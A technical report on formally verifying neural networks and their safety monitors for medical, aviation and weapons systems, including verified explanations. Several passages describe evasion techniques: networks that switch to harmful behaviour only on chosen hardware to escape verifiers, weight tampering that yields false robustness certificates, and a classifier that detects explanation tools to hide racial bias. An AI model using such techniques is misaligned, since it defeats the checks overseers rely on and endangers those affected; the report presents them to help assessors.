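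The computer estimates p from the copies. If the network gives the same answer for all of 100,000 copies, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which makes R about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger R but also makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method certified 49% of the test images as correctly classified under every change smaller than 0.5.

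The guarantee applies to the vote across runs, not to the original network, so a device that runs the network only once gets no benefit. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, up to about 1,000 in a million certificates could be wrong. Running the network 100,000 times for each image may be acceptable for a scan that a doctor reads the next day, but not for a drone that has a second to decide.

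The distance can also be misleading. A change of size 0.5 could alter one pixel value by half the full brightness range. If the same change were spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 pixel values in a typical ImageNet picture, each would move by only a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the certificate would not cover even a slight brightening of the room.

Smoothing certifies that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to a particular image. It cannot prove that an insulin dose stays below 5 units for every glucose history, which requires the exact methods.

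### How a valid proof can mislead

A verifier can work correctly and still give a false impression of safety if the property is written incorrectly. A typing error, for example, can make a property vacuously true. In the competition's file format, the user describes what a counterexample would look like, and the tool reports success if none exists. If the user sets an input's lower limit above its upper limit, no input qualifies, so the tool reports success immediately. Using the wrong units can also mislead. Many networks take inputs scaled to a range such as 0 to 1, so a glucose range written in mg/dL would describe inputs that the device never sends. Engineers can catch both mistakes by also testing a property they know to be false, because a report of success would show that something is wrong with the file.

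A proof can also cover perturbations too small to matter in practice. One problem set in the competition concerns slight movements of a robot's camera indoors. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but these properties cover movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot rolling across a floor shakes far more than that. The set on aircraft parts is more realistic because it includes changes of 5% to 40% in sensor readings. An assessor should ask for the size of the perturbation in physical units and for measurements of how much the real sensor varies.

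Floating-point arithmetic causes a less obvious problem. Most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simple example:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

In single precision, a common format for neural networks, a computer calculates (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ as 0 instead of 1 because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. It gets the right answer if it subtracts before adding 1. Graphics processors often change the order of operations to work faster, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

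An attacker can exploit the difference between a network's exact mathematical version and the network as it runs on a real machine. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of a machine's arithmetic operations and switch to harmful behaviour only on a chosen type of machine. The exact version behaves well, so a verifier that analyses it will not detect the harmful behaviour. The attack worked against every verifier they tested.

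Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for an inexpensive kind of robustness proof. The method computes a number L that limits how fast the gap between the winning class and any other can shrink as the input changes. It certifies an image against all changes up to ε if

gap > L × ε

For example, if L is 8 and ε is 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 2.4, so a gap of 3 is enough.

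For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found certificates that rounding made false, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. He then tampered with the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits, adding a million to each unit in the last hidden layer and making the output layer subtract the effect. These two edits almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large errors when numbers are rounded. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

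Rounding is therefore a small risk for a manufacturer that trains its own network and a larger one for a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier, such as an army that buys a finished network from a contractor. To address this risk, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs for any input within ε and requires a correspondingly larger gap. His method rejected all the certificates he had shown to be false. It rejects few genuine certificates on most of his networks, but more on the CIFAR-10 one. It also assumes that the machine rounds each operation in the standard way, so the assessor needs to know which hardware and software will run the network.

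### Wrong answers and proofs that a computer can check

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong:

| Tool | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
| --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
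| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every error is a false proof. Agate's developer blames its errors on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. For certification, a false proof is much worse than an invalid counterexample, because engineers will notice that the counterexample is invalid when they run the network on it.

The organisers can catch a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample or the right answer is already known, so some problem sets are designed with known answers. One encodes logic puzzles as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on that set. Another was built with counterexamples that common search methods are unlikely to find, and the winner made its only error on that one.

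Elsewhere, a false proof can earn full points if nobody finds a counterexample. ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, and it scored 100% on the set because no counterexample was found. The overall winner proved 123. ACT's other 77 proofs may be correct, but it made errors on two other sets. The transformer set is also a poor test of whether a verifier is sound, because its designers had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples. SobolBox reports a property as proved when its sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound, but they earned points whenever they happened to be right.

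Running several verifiers can solve more problems than running one. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, found that the best tools each solve many problems that others cannot. Agreement between tools is also some evidence that a result is correct, but tools that share code may share a bug. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN.

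A better remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, the certificate would list the three cases from branch and bound and explain how to combine the input limits in each:

- h₁ and h₂ active: double x₁ ≤ 1 and subtract 1, which gives y = 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1.
- h₁ active, h₂ inactive: add x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0, which gives y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.
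- h₁ inactive: add half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of x₂ ≤ 1, which gives y = h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is right, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the cases or chose the multipliers. A bug in the verifier may therefore produce a certificate that fails the check, but it cannot cause the checker to accept a false property.

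Proof certificates would make certification easier. An assessor would have to trust only the checker, which can be small enough to verify formally. It would matter less who wrote the verifier, even if an AI did, as with Vibecheck. Certificates would also fit EASA's proposal that a tool may not need qualification if somebody independently verifies all its output. In the vancomycin study, they would have removed the need to assume the solver's answer was correct.

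Certificates can be very large, since a proof with a million splits needs an entry for each case that remains at the end. A checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong property, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't cover rounding in the device.

Researchers have built verifiers that produce certificates, but the competition does not yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal. Until then, a manufacturer that wants checkable proofs has to choose a verifier that produces them, and may have to accept a slower one.

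## Proving properties of the software and safety monitors around the network

Engineers can put a small conventional program between a network and the machine it controls, and prove that the program stops every dangerous command. They don't need to prove anything about the network itself, because the proof allows for any command it might output. The proof therefore holds however large the network is, and remains valid after retraining.

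The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches to the backup when necessary. In aviation this is called runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) is a voluntary standard for functions that developers cannot certify by traditional methods such as DO-178C. It adds a component that manages the incoming data. The protective components must still meet the assurance level that a safety assessment assigns them, but the complex function need not. The manufacturer can also upgrade the complex function later with less recertification.

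The "complex controller" can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground. If it predicts a crash, it takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

### What the proof has to show

A monitor that waits until a limit is broken is too late. Engineers therefore work with what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. If R is a set of such states, they have to prove that

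1. every state in R is within the limits;
2. if the system is in R and the backup takes over, the system stays within R; and
3. the monitor accepts a command from the network only if the system will still be in R at the next check.

If the system starts in R, it never leaves, because at every check either the network's command or the backup keeps it there. The network's weights do not appear in any of the three statements.

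The monitor needs a margin, because the system keeps moving between checks. Suppose the radar-hunting drone flies at 50 metres per second towards the edge of its search area, and its backup is a turn at a bank angle of 45 degrees. Ignoring wind and the time it takes to bank, the radius of the turn is

speed² / (g × tan 45°) = 2,500 / 9.8 ≈ 255 metres

If the monitor checks once a second, the drone can fly another 50 metres before the turn starts, and its position estimate may be wrong by 50 metres. The backup must therefore take over at least 355 metres from the edge. A monitor that triggered the backup based on distance alone would put about 14% of the 10-by-10-kilometre square off limits.

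### An insulin pump with a monitor

The proof for the insulin pump depends heavily on the model of the patient. The numbers here are illustrative and not clinical advice.

Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL over several hours, and that the pump must never push her glucose below 70. The backup simply stops delivery. Since the pump cannot take insulin back, the monitor has to keep track of active insulin, which the pump has delivered but which has not yet acted. If G is her glucose and I is her active insulin, the lowest level she can reach after the pump stops is

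floor = G − 40 × I

The monitor allows a dose of d units only if

floor − 40 × d ≥ 70

When a unit of insulin acts, G falls by 40 and I falls by 1, so the floor stays the same. Food and glucose from her liver can only raise it. Only a new dose lowers the floor, and the monitor blocks any dose that would bring it below 70. Her glucose is never below the floor, so it never falls below 70.

If her glucose is 250 and 4 units are active, the floor is 90 and the monitor allows at most half a unit. If the network recommends 2 units, the pump delivers nothing.

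However, glucose sensors lag behind the blood. Suppose the reading of 250 is 15 minutes old and half a unit of insulin has acted since. Her glucose is now 230, with 3.5 units still active. A monitor that combined the old reading with the current active insulin would calculate a floor of 250 − 140 = 110 and allow a whole unit. Her glucose could then fall to 230 − 40 × 4.5 = 50. To avoid this, the monitor must use the insulin that was active at the time of the reading, plus any doses since. That gives the correct floor of 90. If the sensor can also read 20 mg/dL too high, the monitor must subtract another 20 and cannot allow any dose.

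An error in the patient model is harder to fix. Suppose the monitor correctly allows half a unit, so 4 units are active at a glucose of 230. If she has just been for a long run, each unit might lower her glucose by 50 instead of 40. Her glucose could then fall to 230 − 200 = 30, which could kill her. This could happen even though the software did what the engineers proved it would. The backup cannot help, because the insulin is already in her body. Exercise can also lower glucose directly, and the model does not include this effect.

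The manufacturer could add a larger safety margin by assuming that each unit lowers glucose by 80. At 250, the monitor would then allow only 2.25 units of active insulin, which would leave her at 160 on an ordinary day. Meals are an even bigger problem. If her glucose is 110 before breakfast and she needs 5 units to cover the food, the original monitor would allow only one. The monitor would have to account for the planned meal, and its guarantee would then depend on her eating it.

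### Shields and reachability analysis

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, and a system can learn one by trial and error. Researchers often call a monitor around a learned policy a shield. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), the shield predicts the next state and allows the policy's action only if that state lies in a formally verified safe set. Otherwise it substitutes a backup action. A second neural network defines the safe set, so the method can be used where nobody can derive a formula for the set. The guarantee assumes that the shield's model of how the system responds to each action is exact, an assumption that failed for the patient after her run.

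Engineers can sometimes use checks during operation instead of proving in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that accepts a command only if it finds that a safe escape plan would still exist afterwards. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, the method prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

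Such monitors can be overcautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that they evaluate a command by what the backup could do next, not by what the main controller would do. A drone might be able to fly safely between two buildings, but if its backup is a wide turn, the monitor will keep it out of the gap.

Reachability analysis avoids overrides by proving that the network itself is safe within its control loop. The engineer starts with a range of possible states, calculates every command the network could give in those states, and works out where those commands could take the system. The engineer repeats this for each time step, and the network passes if no range includes an unsafe state.

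The main difficulty is that small overestimates accumulate. Suppose a drone is between 9 and 10 metres off its planned line, and its network halves that distance every second. After one second it is between 4.5 and 5 metres off. A crude tool treats the distance and the correction as independent, so it combines the smallest distance with the largest correction (9 − 5 = 4) and the largest distance with the smallest correction (10 − 4.5 = 5.5). The tool's range widens by half every second instead of halving. After ten seconds it is about 58 metres wide, while the true range is about a millimetre. Better tools track how the correction depends on the distance, much like the linear bounds for single networks.

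The result normally covers only the period analysed, but it extends to all later times if the range eventually fits inside the starting range. Retraining invalidates the result, so a monitor is more practical for a drone that gets new weights every week.

### A monitor on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) reports September 2024 tests of a safety monitor aboard the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The monitor enforced an altitude floor and ceiling, a boundary on the map, and a limit on g-forces. It can supervise an AI, but in these tests it supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break these limits. Its backup maneuver was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

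Instead of switching abruptly, the monitor blended the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable states. The monitor completed all 14 test points over five flights and kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and map boundary.

The g-forces, however, sometimes slightly exceeded the 4 g limit. The monitor limited the commanded g-force, but the actual force could overshoot the command, which was impossible in the monitor's simplified model of the aircraft. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the monitor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limits, but they chose not to. The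 monitor also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor.

### How well proofs of conventional software have worked

A monitor is ordinary software, so earlier software proofs are a good guide to what engineers can achieve. Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, has no drivers. The developers of its automatic train control used the B method, in which engineers write an abstract specification, refine it step by step into code, and prove that each step preserves the required properties. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system safety mailing list, reports that the project produced 86,000 lines of code and 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved all but 8.1% of the statements automatically, and people spent 7.1 person-months guiding the proofs of the remaining 2,250 or so.

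The proofs covered only the safety-critical functions, and they could not show that the specification was right or that the brakes would work as assumed. According to CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, the software is still in service after more than 25 years. CLEARSY sells the proof tool, but that length of service is still good evidence that the method is practical.

A monitor also depends on the operating system beneath it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee fails if an operating-system fault crashes the monitor or the backup. One remedy is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification and that, if engineers configure it correctly, one program cannot alter another's data without permission. A faulty network could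 then run on the same computer as its monitor without being able to corrupt it.

This took far more work than the metro proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the 2009 version's 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, and the whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design and new research tools. The developers found 144 bugs while verifying the C code, compared with 16 found earlier through testing and use.

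seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside the proofs. The hardware must work correctly, as must about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes leaks through timing. Not every proof applies to every type of processor, so an assessor should check the exact configuration.

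The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). DARPA's *HACMS* describes how professional hackers took over the original software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt the software, using seL4 to separate the camera from the critical functions. The hackers then tried for six weeks to break in and failed. Even when DARPA gave them access to the camera software, they could not get any further, including during a flight with people on board in February 2017.

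*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the step from the kernel proofs to the security of the whole helicopter was an informal argument. A hacked camera could send false images, so another program had to check its data. A neural network behind the same barrier could likewise send a correctly formatted command to fly into a hill, and only a monitor with terrain data could stop it.

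Engineers are still putting seL4 into new systems. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration with its mission software for autonomous aircraft.

### Infusion pumps and collision avoidance

The metro and seL4 show that large proofs are feasible, but not how much of a device's safety they can cover. Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, give unusually clear figures. Together with FDA researchers, they studied a generic pump that delivers pain medication when the patient presses a button. They translated the FDA's reference design by hand into a model with more than 50 states and 100 transitions, then tried to verify the FDA's 97 safety requirements:

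| Result | Requirements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified in the model | 20 | The patient cannot get an extra dose during the start-up test |
| Formalisable, but the model lacked detail | 23 | A fault stops the pump without completing the current stroke |
| Not formalisable, but checkable in the finished pump | 31 | Every log entry has a date and time |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow rates "should be minimal" |

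Formal verification therefore settled about a fifth of the requirements. One of these originally required the start-up test to finish within a set time. The model did not include the details of the test, so Kim and colleagues instead proved that the pump raises an alarm if the test takes too long. Software generated most of the pump's code from the verified model, but people wrote the code that connected it to the hardware, and they tested that code rather than proving it correct.

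The FDA intended such models as a starting point for manufacturers to adapt. The University of Pennsylvania's project website, *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*, does not claim that the material is complete or correct, and manufacturers must still verify and validate their own pumps.

ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system from which the ACAS Xu networks derive, uses a huge table of scores to tell pilots to climb, descend, or avoid climbing or descending. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) estimate that checking the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. They instead proved which positions and speeds are safe for each piece of advice, where "safe" means that the other aircraft cannot come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Any version of the table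 can then be compared with these safe regions.

Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues let it manoeuvre in any way, however unhelpful, within a limit on its acceleration. Without such a limit no proof is possible, because a more agile aircraft could always force a collision. The proof also assumes that the pilot follows the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany even though an earlier system had given both crews correct instructions, because one crew followed the air traffic controller instead.

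These proofs take a lot of expert work, but they are becoming easier to write. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reduced one part of an ACAS X proof from more than 200 steps to 16. The new proof connects a readable definition of the safe region to one that a computer can check quickly.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Even a perfectly verified monitor can only act on what it measures. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a monitor that uses the same faulty camera data as the main controller can fail at the same time. If glare hides a pedestrian from both, the monitor will approve the command to drive on. Giving the monitor a radar sensor would reduce this risk, since glare does not affect radar.

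The backup can also be dangerous. If a patient rolls onto her glucose sensor in her sleep, the pressure can make it read too low. The monitor would then stop her insulin, which she cannot safely go without for long. The proof would not reveal this danger, because it covers only low glucose. Stopping a car might be safe in a car park but deadly in the fast lane of a motorway. ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the backup, but someone then has to test whether that person can understand the situation and react in time.

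Frequent false alarms make a system less useful, and people may switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them. If the drone's monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly intervenes once in 10,000 checks, it will average nearly two wrong interventions per half-hour flight. A manufacturer should therefore report how often the monitor intervened unnecessarily and how often the system still completed its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing monitors for cars focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. Such monitors could allow a series of detours that are each safe but together leave an ambulance without enough charge to reach the hospital.

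For weapons, the most serious gap is that no sensor measures whether a target is lawful. A monitor can keep the drone inside its square, stop it after half an hour and require the operator's permission for each attack. It could also block an attack if the network is less than 99% confident that the target is a radar, but that check would rely on the network it is supposed to guard against. A rule against attacks within 500 metres of a listed school or hospital would be independent of the network and easy to verify. However, it would protect only the buildings on the list, so an outdated record like the one in Minab would make it fail.

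## Explanations that come with a proof

A safety monitor can block a dangerous dose, but the patient and her doctor don't learn why the network recommended it. Most explanation software estimates which inputs mattered. Since 2018, researchers have also developed explanations that a program can prove correct, often with the same verifiers that prove properties of trained networks.

### What the common methods compute

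Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For the insulin network, the weights might show that each extra 10 mg/dL of glucose adds 0.1 units to the dose near this patient's current readings. A saliency map does a similar job for images, colouring each pixel by how much the output changes when that pixel changes slightly.

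SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from 1950s game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input features. The value of a set S of features, written v(S), is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. A feature's score is the average of

v(S with the feature) − v(S)

over every order in which the features could join the set. With 20 features there are about a million sets to evaluate, so the software normally estimates the scores.

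All three methods can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Some kinds of saliency map hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that judged real records by race but switched to a harmless feature when it detected the artificial inputs that explanation software generates. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless feature. A supplier could use the same technique to hide how its system makes decisions.

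### How a decisive feature can score zero

Better sampling would not solve the problem that Huang and Marques-Silva describe in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They found that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above one that determines it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

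| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. The value of x₁ guarantees this, and changing x₂ makes no difference. The average output is 0.75 if both inputs vary, 1 if only x₁ stays fixed, and 1.25 if only x₂ stays fixed. The scores are therefore

x₁: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

x₂: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

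Shapley values, which score each input's contribution to a prediction, can rank an irrelevant input above the one that decides the output. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article by Marques-Silva and Huang, describes a hypothetical college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student does. The model predicts one activity for every honours student, whatever their field of study. Yet for an honours student in the sciences, field of study scores −0.5, while honours status scores 0 because its two contributions cancel out. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

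One objection is that SHAP scores measure something other than whether a feature can change the prediction. This is partly true, since learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that it is hard to imagine any meaning of the scores that would not mislead a decision-maker when the decisive feature gets zero. That reply is convincing for clinicians, who will probably read a score as showing which feature made the difference. But the examples are constructed, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in models that hospitals use.

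Létoffé and colleagues blame the choice of v, not Shapley's formula. They propose basing v(S) on whether fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With this v, x₁ in the example scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) instead uses network verification to compute provable bounds on the exact SHAP scores. These bounds limit the estimation error, which would help an assessor who doubts the software's sampling. They would not change what the scores mean, and in the example an exact calculation still gives x₁ a score of zero.

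### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

Suppose a model f receives an input v. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every x in X that agrees with v on S: f(x) = f(v)

A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of this kind, so dropping any feature would break the guarantee. It shows why the system gave this output. A contrastive explanation shows why the system didn't give a different output. It is a minimal set of features whose change could alter the output while all the others stay fixed.

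For example, a gas compressor station might have an alarm that sounds when the pressure is high (A) and the relief valve is stuck (B), or when there is gas in the building (C).

| Situation | Sufficient explanations | Contrastive explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B true, C false | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| All three true | {A, B}, {C} | {A, C}, {B, C} |

When A and B are true and C is false, keeping A and B true guarantees the alarm, and correcting either one would silence it. When all three are true, correcting the pressure alone is not enough, because the gas still triggers the alarm. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every sufficient one, because otherwise someone could silence the alarm while leaving in place a set of facts that guarantees it. Software can use this to compute all explanations of one kind from all explanations of the other.

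When A, B and C are all true, {A, B} and {C} are equally valid explanations, and a proof gives no reason to prefer either. An operator who sees only {A, B} might walk into a building full of gas to free the valve. The designer has to decide which explanation is more urgent, or show both. Scores can help with this. Under the simple 1-or-0 version of v, C scores 2/3 and A and B score 1/6 each, which would at least direct attention to the gas.

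### Finding an explanation by freeing features

The basic algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its actual value. It lets one feature vary and calls a verifier to check whether the output can change. If the verifier proves that the output cannot change, the feature stays free for the rest of the procedure. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again and adds it to the explanation. It then repeats these steps for each remaining feature.

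Suppose all three of the alarm's conditions are true and the algorithm takes them in alphabetical order. It can free A and then B, because C alone still guarantees the alarm. It cannot free C as well, so the result is {C}. If it starts with C instead, it frees C and has to keep A and B. The order therefore determines which explanation the user sees and can affect its length, because a minimal explanation is not always the smallest one.

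*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this algorithm to images, starting with the pixels that least influence the network's confidence. For handwritten digits, this order produced explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. With no extra computation, the algorithm also produces a counterexample for each pixel in an explanation, which is an altered image that the network classifies differently.

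Some explanations include surprising parts of the image. For a handwritten "2", the explanation included black background pixels as well as the white stroke, because white pixels in those places could have made the digit a "0" or a "3". Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The explanations mostly followed the painted lines, but some included bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, apparently because the network uses the absence of a line there.

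These proofs cover only changes of at most ε to the free pixels. For one picture of a "0", the network's answer could not change when ε was 1%, so the explanation contained no pixels. As ε increased, the explanation included more of the digit. Such an explanation therefore means little unless the user also knows ε.

The limit also matters when comparing methods. Anchors looks for image regions that are almost sufficient for the prediction. Wu and colleagues combined the regions it chose with up to 1,000 other images. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs preserved the prediction every time. All of VeriX's explanations are robust, but against much smaller changes. For traffic signs, ε was 0.5%, or about one brightness level out of 255, so the proofs do not cover a new background.

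VeriX is slow mainly because it calls the verifier once for every feature. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, and VeriX allows up to 300 seconds per call, so one explanation could take 65 hours. In practice it took about three minutes for a digit and 14 for a traffic sign, while LIME and Anchors took less than half a minute. If the verifier times out, the algorithm can keep the feature. The explanation is then still sufficient, but it may be longer than necessary.

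### How large the networks can be

Newer methods call the verifier less often or reduce the computation each call needs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first looks for an explanation in a smaller, simplified version of the network, built so that any sufficient explanation for it also holds for the original. If that explanation is too long, the method adds detail to the simplified network and tries again.

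*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tests many features together where possible, reuses the verifier's earlier case splits, and begins each search for a counterexample near the previous one. For a network with 100 ReLU units that classifies small photographs, these techniques cut the average time from 468 seconds to 14.

Larger networks need a different approach because the verifier often times out. On a network with about 230,000 units, the usual algorithm took more than seven hours per photograph and never found a counterexample, so it could not show that any pixel in the explanation was necessary. De Palma and colleagues therefore let an undecided pixel keep varying during later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. They then divide the pixels into those the verifier has proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and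 those still undecided. The last two groups make up the explanation.

| Images | ReLU units | Permitted change (ε) | Pixels in the explanation | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 20 | 10% | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
| Digits | 100 | 20% | 83 of 784 | 48 seconds |
| Digits | About 25,000 | 25% | 255 of 784 | 10 minutes |
| Digits | About 230,000 | 25% | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
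| Photographs | About 230,000 | 6% | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

The results for the largest network are averages over only three images each, and its developers had trained it to be easy to verify. Its explanations cover 58% of a digit and 72% of a photograph. For the digits, the verifier could not decide about more than half of the pixels in the explanation. A radiologist would learn almost nothing from being told that a diagnosis depended on 72% of the scan, even with a valid proof.

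### Medical examples and tests with people

The medical examples in this research still serve only to illustrate the methods. De Palma and colleagues demonstrate theirs on a small network trained on a well-known breast cancer dataset with nine inputs per patient, and no clinician used the result. With so few inputs, the explanations are short enough to read, so patient records are a more promising use than scans.

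Wu and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin disease model whose explanation mentions only the patient's lesions, although people with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses. A proved explanation would have to include skin tone if changing it within the permitted range could change the diagnosis. This would help an assessor look for bias, although each proof covers only one patient's case.

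The two teams measured length, computing time and the number of counterexamples, but neither tested whether people understand the explanations. The closest evidence comes from the original work on Anchors. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's answers, and the students did better and worked faster with if-then rules than with weighted sums like LIME's. Sufficient explanations are also if-then rules, so this is encouraging, but a nurse on a night shift may not respond as the students did.

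### What a proved explanation would satisfy

Contrastive explanations fit European law best because they directly show how different data would have changed the decision, which is the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice has suggested. The software would still have to choose changes that make sense to the patient. For example, telling patients that the decision would have been different if they were ten years younger may be true, but it doesn't help them decide what to do.

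A sufficient explanation is better suited to an assessor who wants to rule something out. Suppose a hospital's scanner prints its name in the corner of each image, and the assessor worries that the network uses the name to guess which patients are seriously ill. A proof could show that, for a particular scan, no change in that corner would have altered the diagnosis, which a heat map can't guarantee.

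Both kinds of explanation concern individual outputs. *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI* (Bollig, 2025) distinguishes a model whose decisions people can understand from one whose functioning they can understand, and links Article 13 of the AI Act to the second. Directive 3000.09 similarly calls for technologies that personnel can explain. Even many proved explanations of individual outputs would not, on their own, satisfy Article 13 or the directive.

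The set X also affects the result. If it includes impossible glucose histories that jump from 40 to 400 mg/dL in five minutes, the algorithm may keep readings in the explanation only to guard against those histories. Excluding them gives shorter explanations, but the engineer must show that the device never receives such data, perhaps because it rejects a faulty sensor's readings.

A proof also does not make the reason medically sound. For the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues studied, a verifier might prove that asthma and an age under 50 are sufficient for the prediction "low risk". This would accurately describe the model's mistake about asthma. The proof would make the error easier to notice if someone with medical knowledge read it.

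### Models that people can read

The readable models that Rudin recommends need no proof of faithfulness, because each model is its own explanation. She argues that they often lose little accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. In her best-known example, a list of three rules using only age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

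The case is weaker for images, where individual pixels mean little. Rudin and others have built networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as a bird's beak with beaks from the training images. The user can see which examples the network matched, but the calculation of similarity is also hard to interpret.

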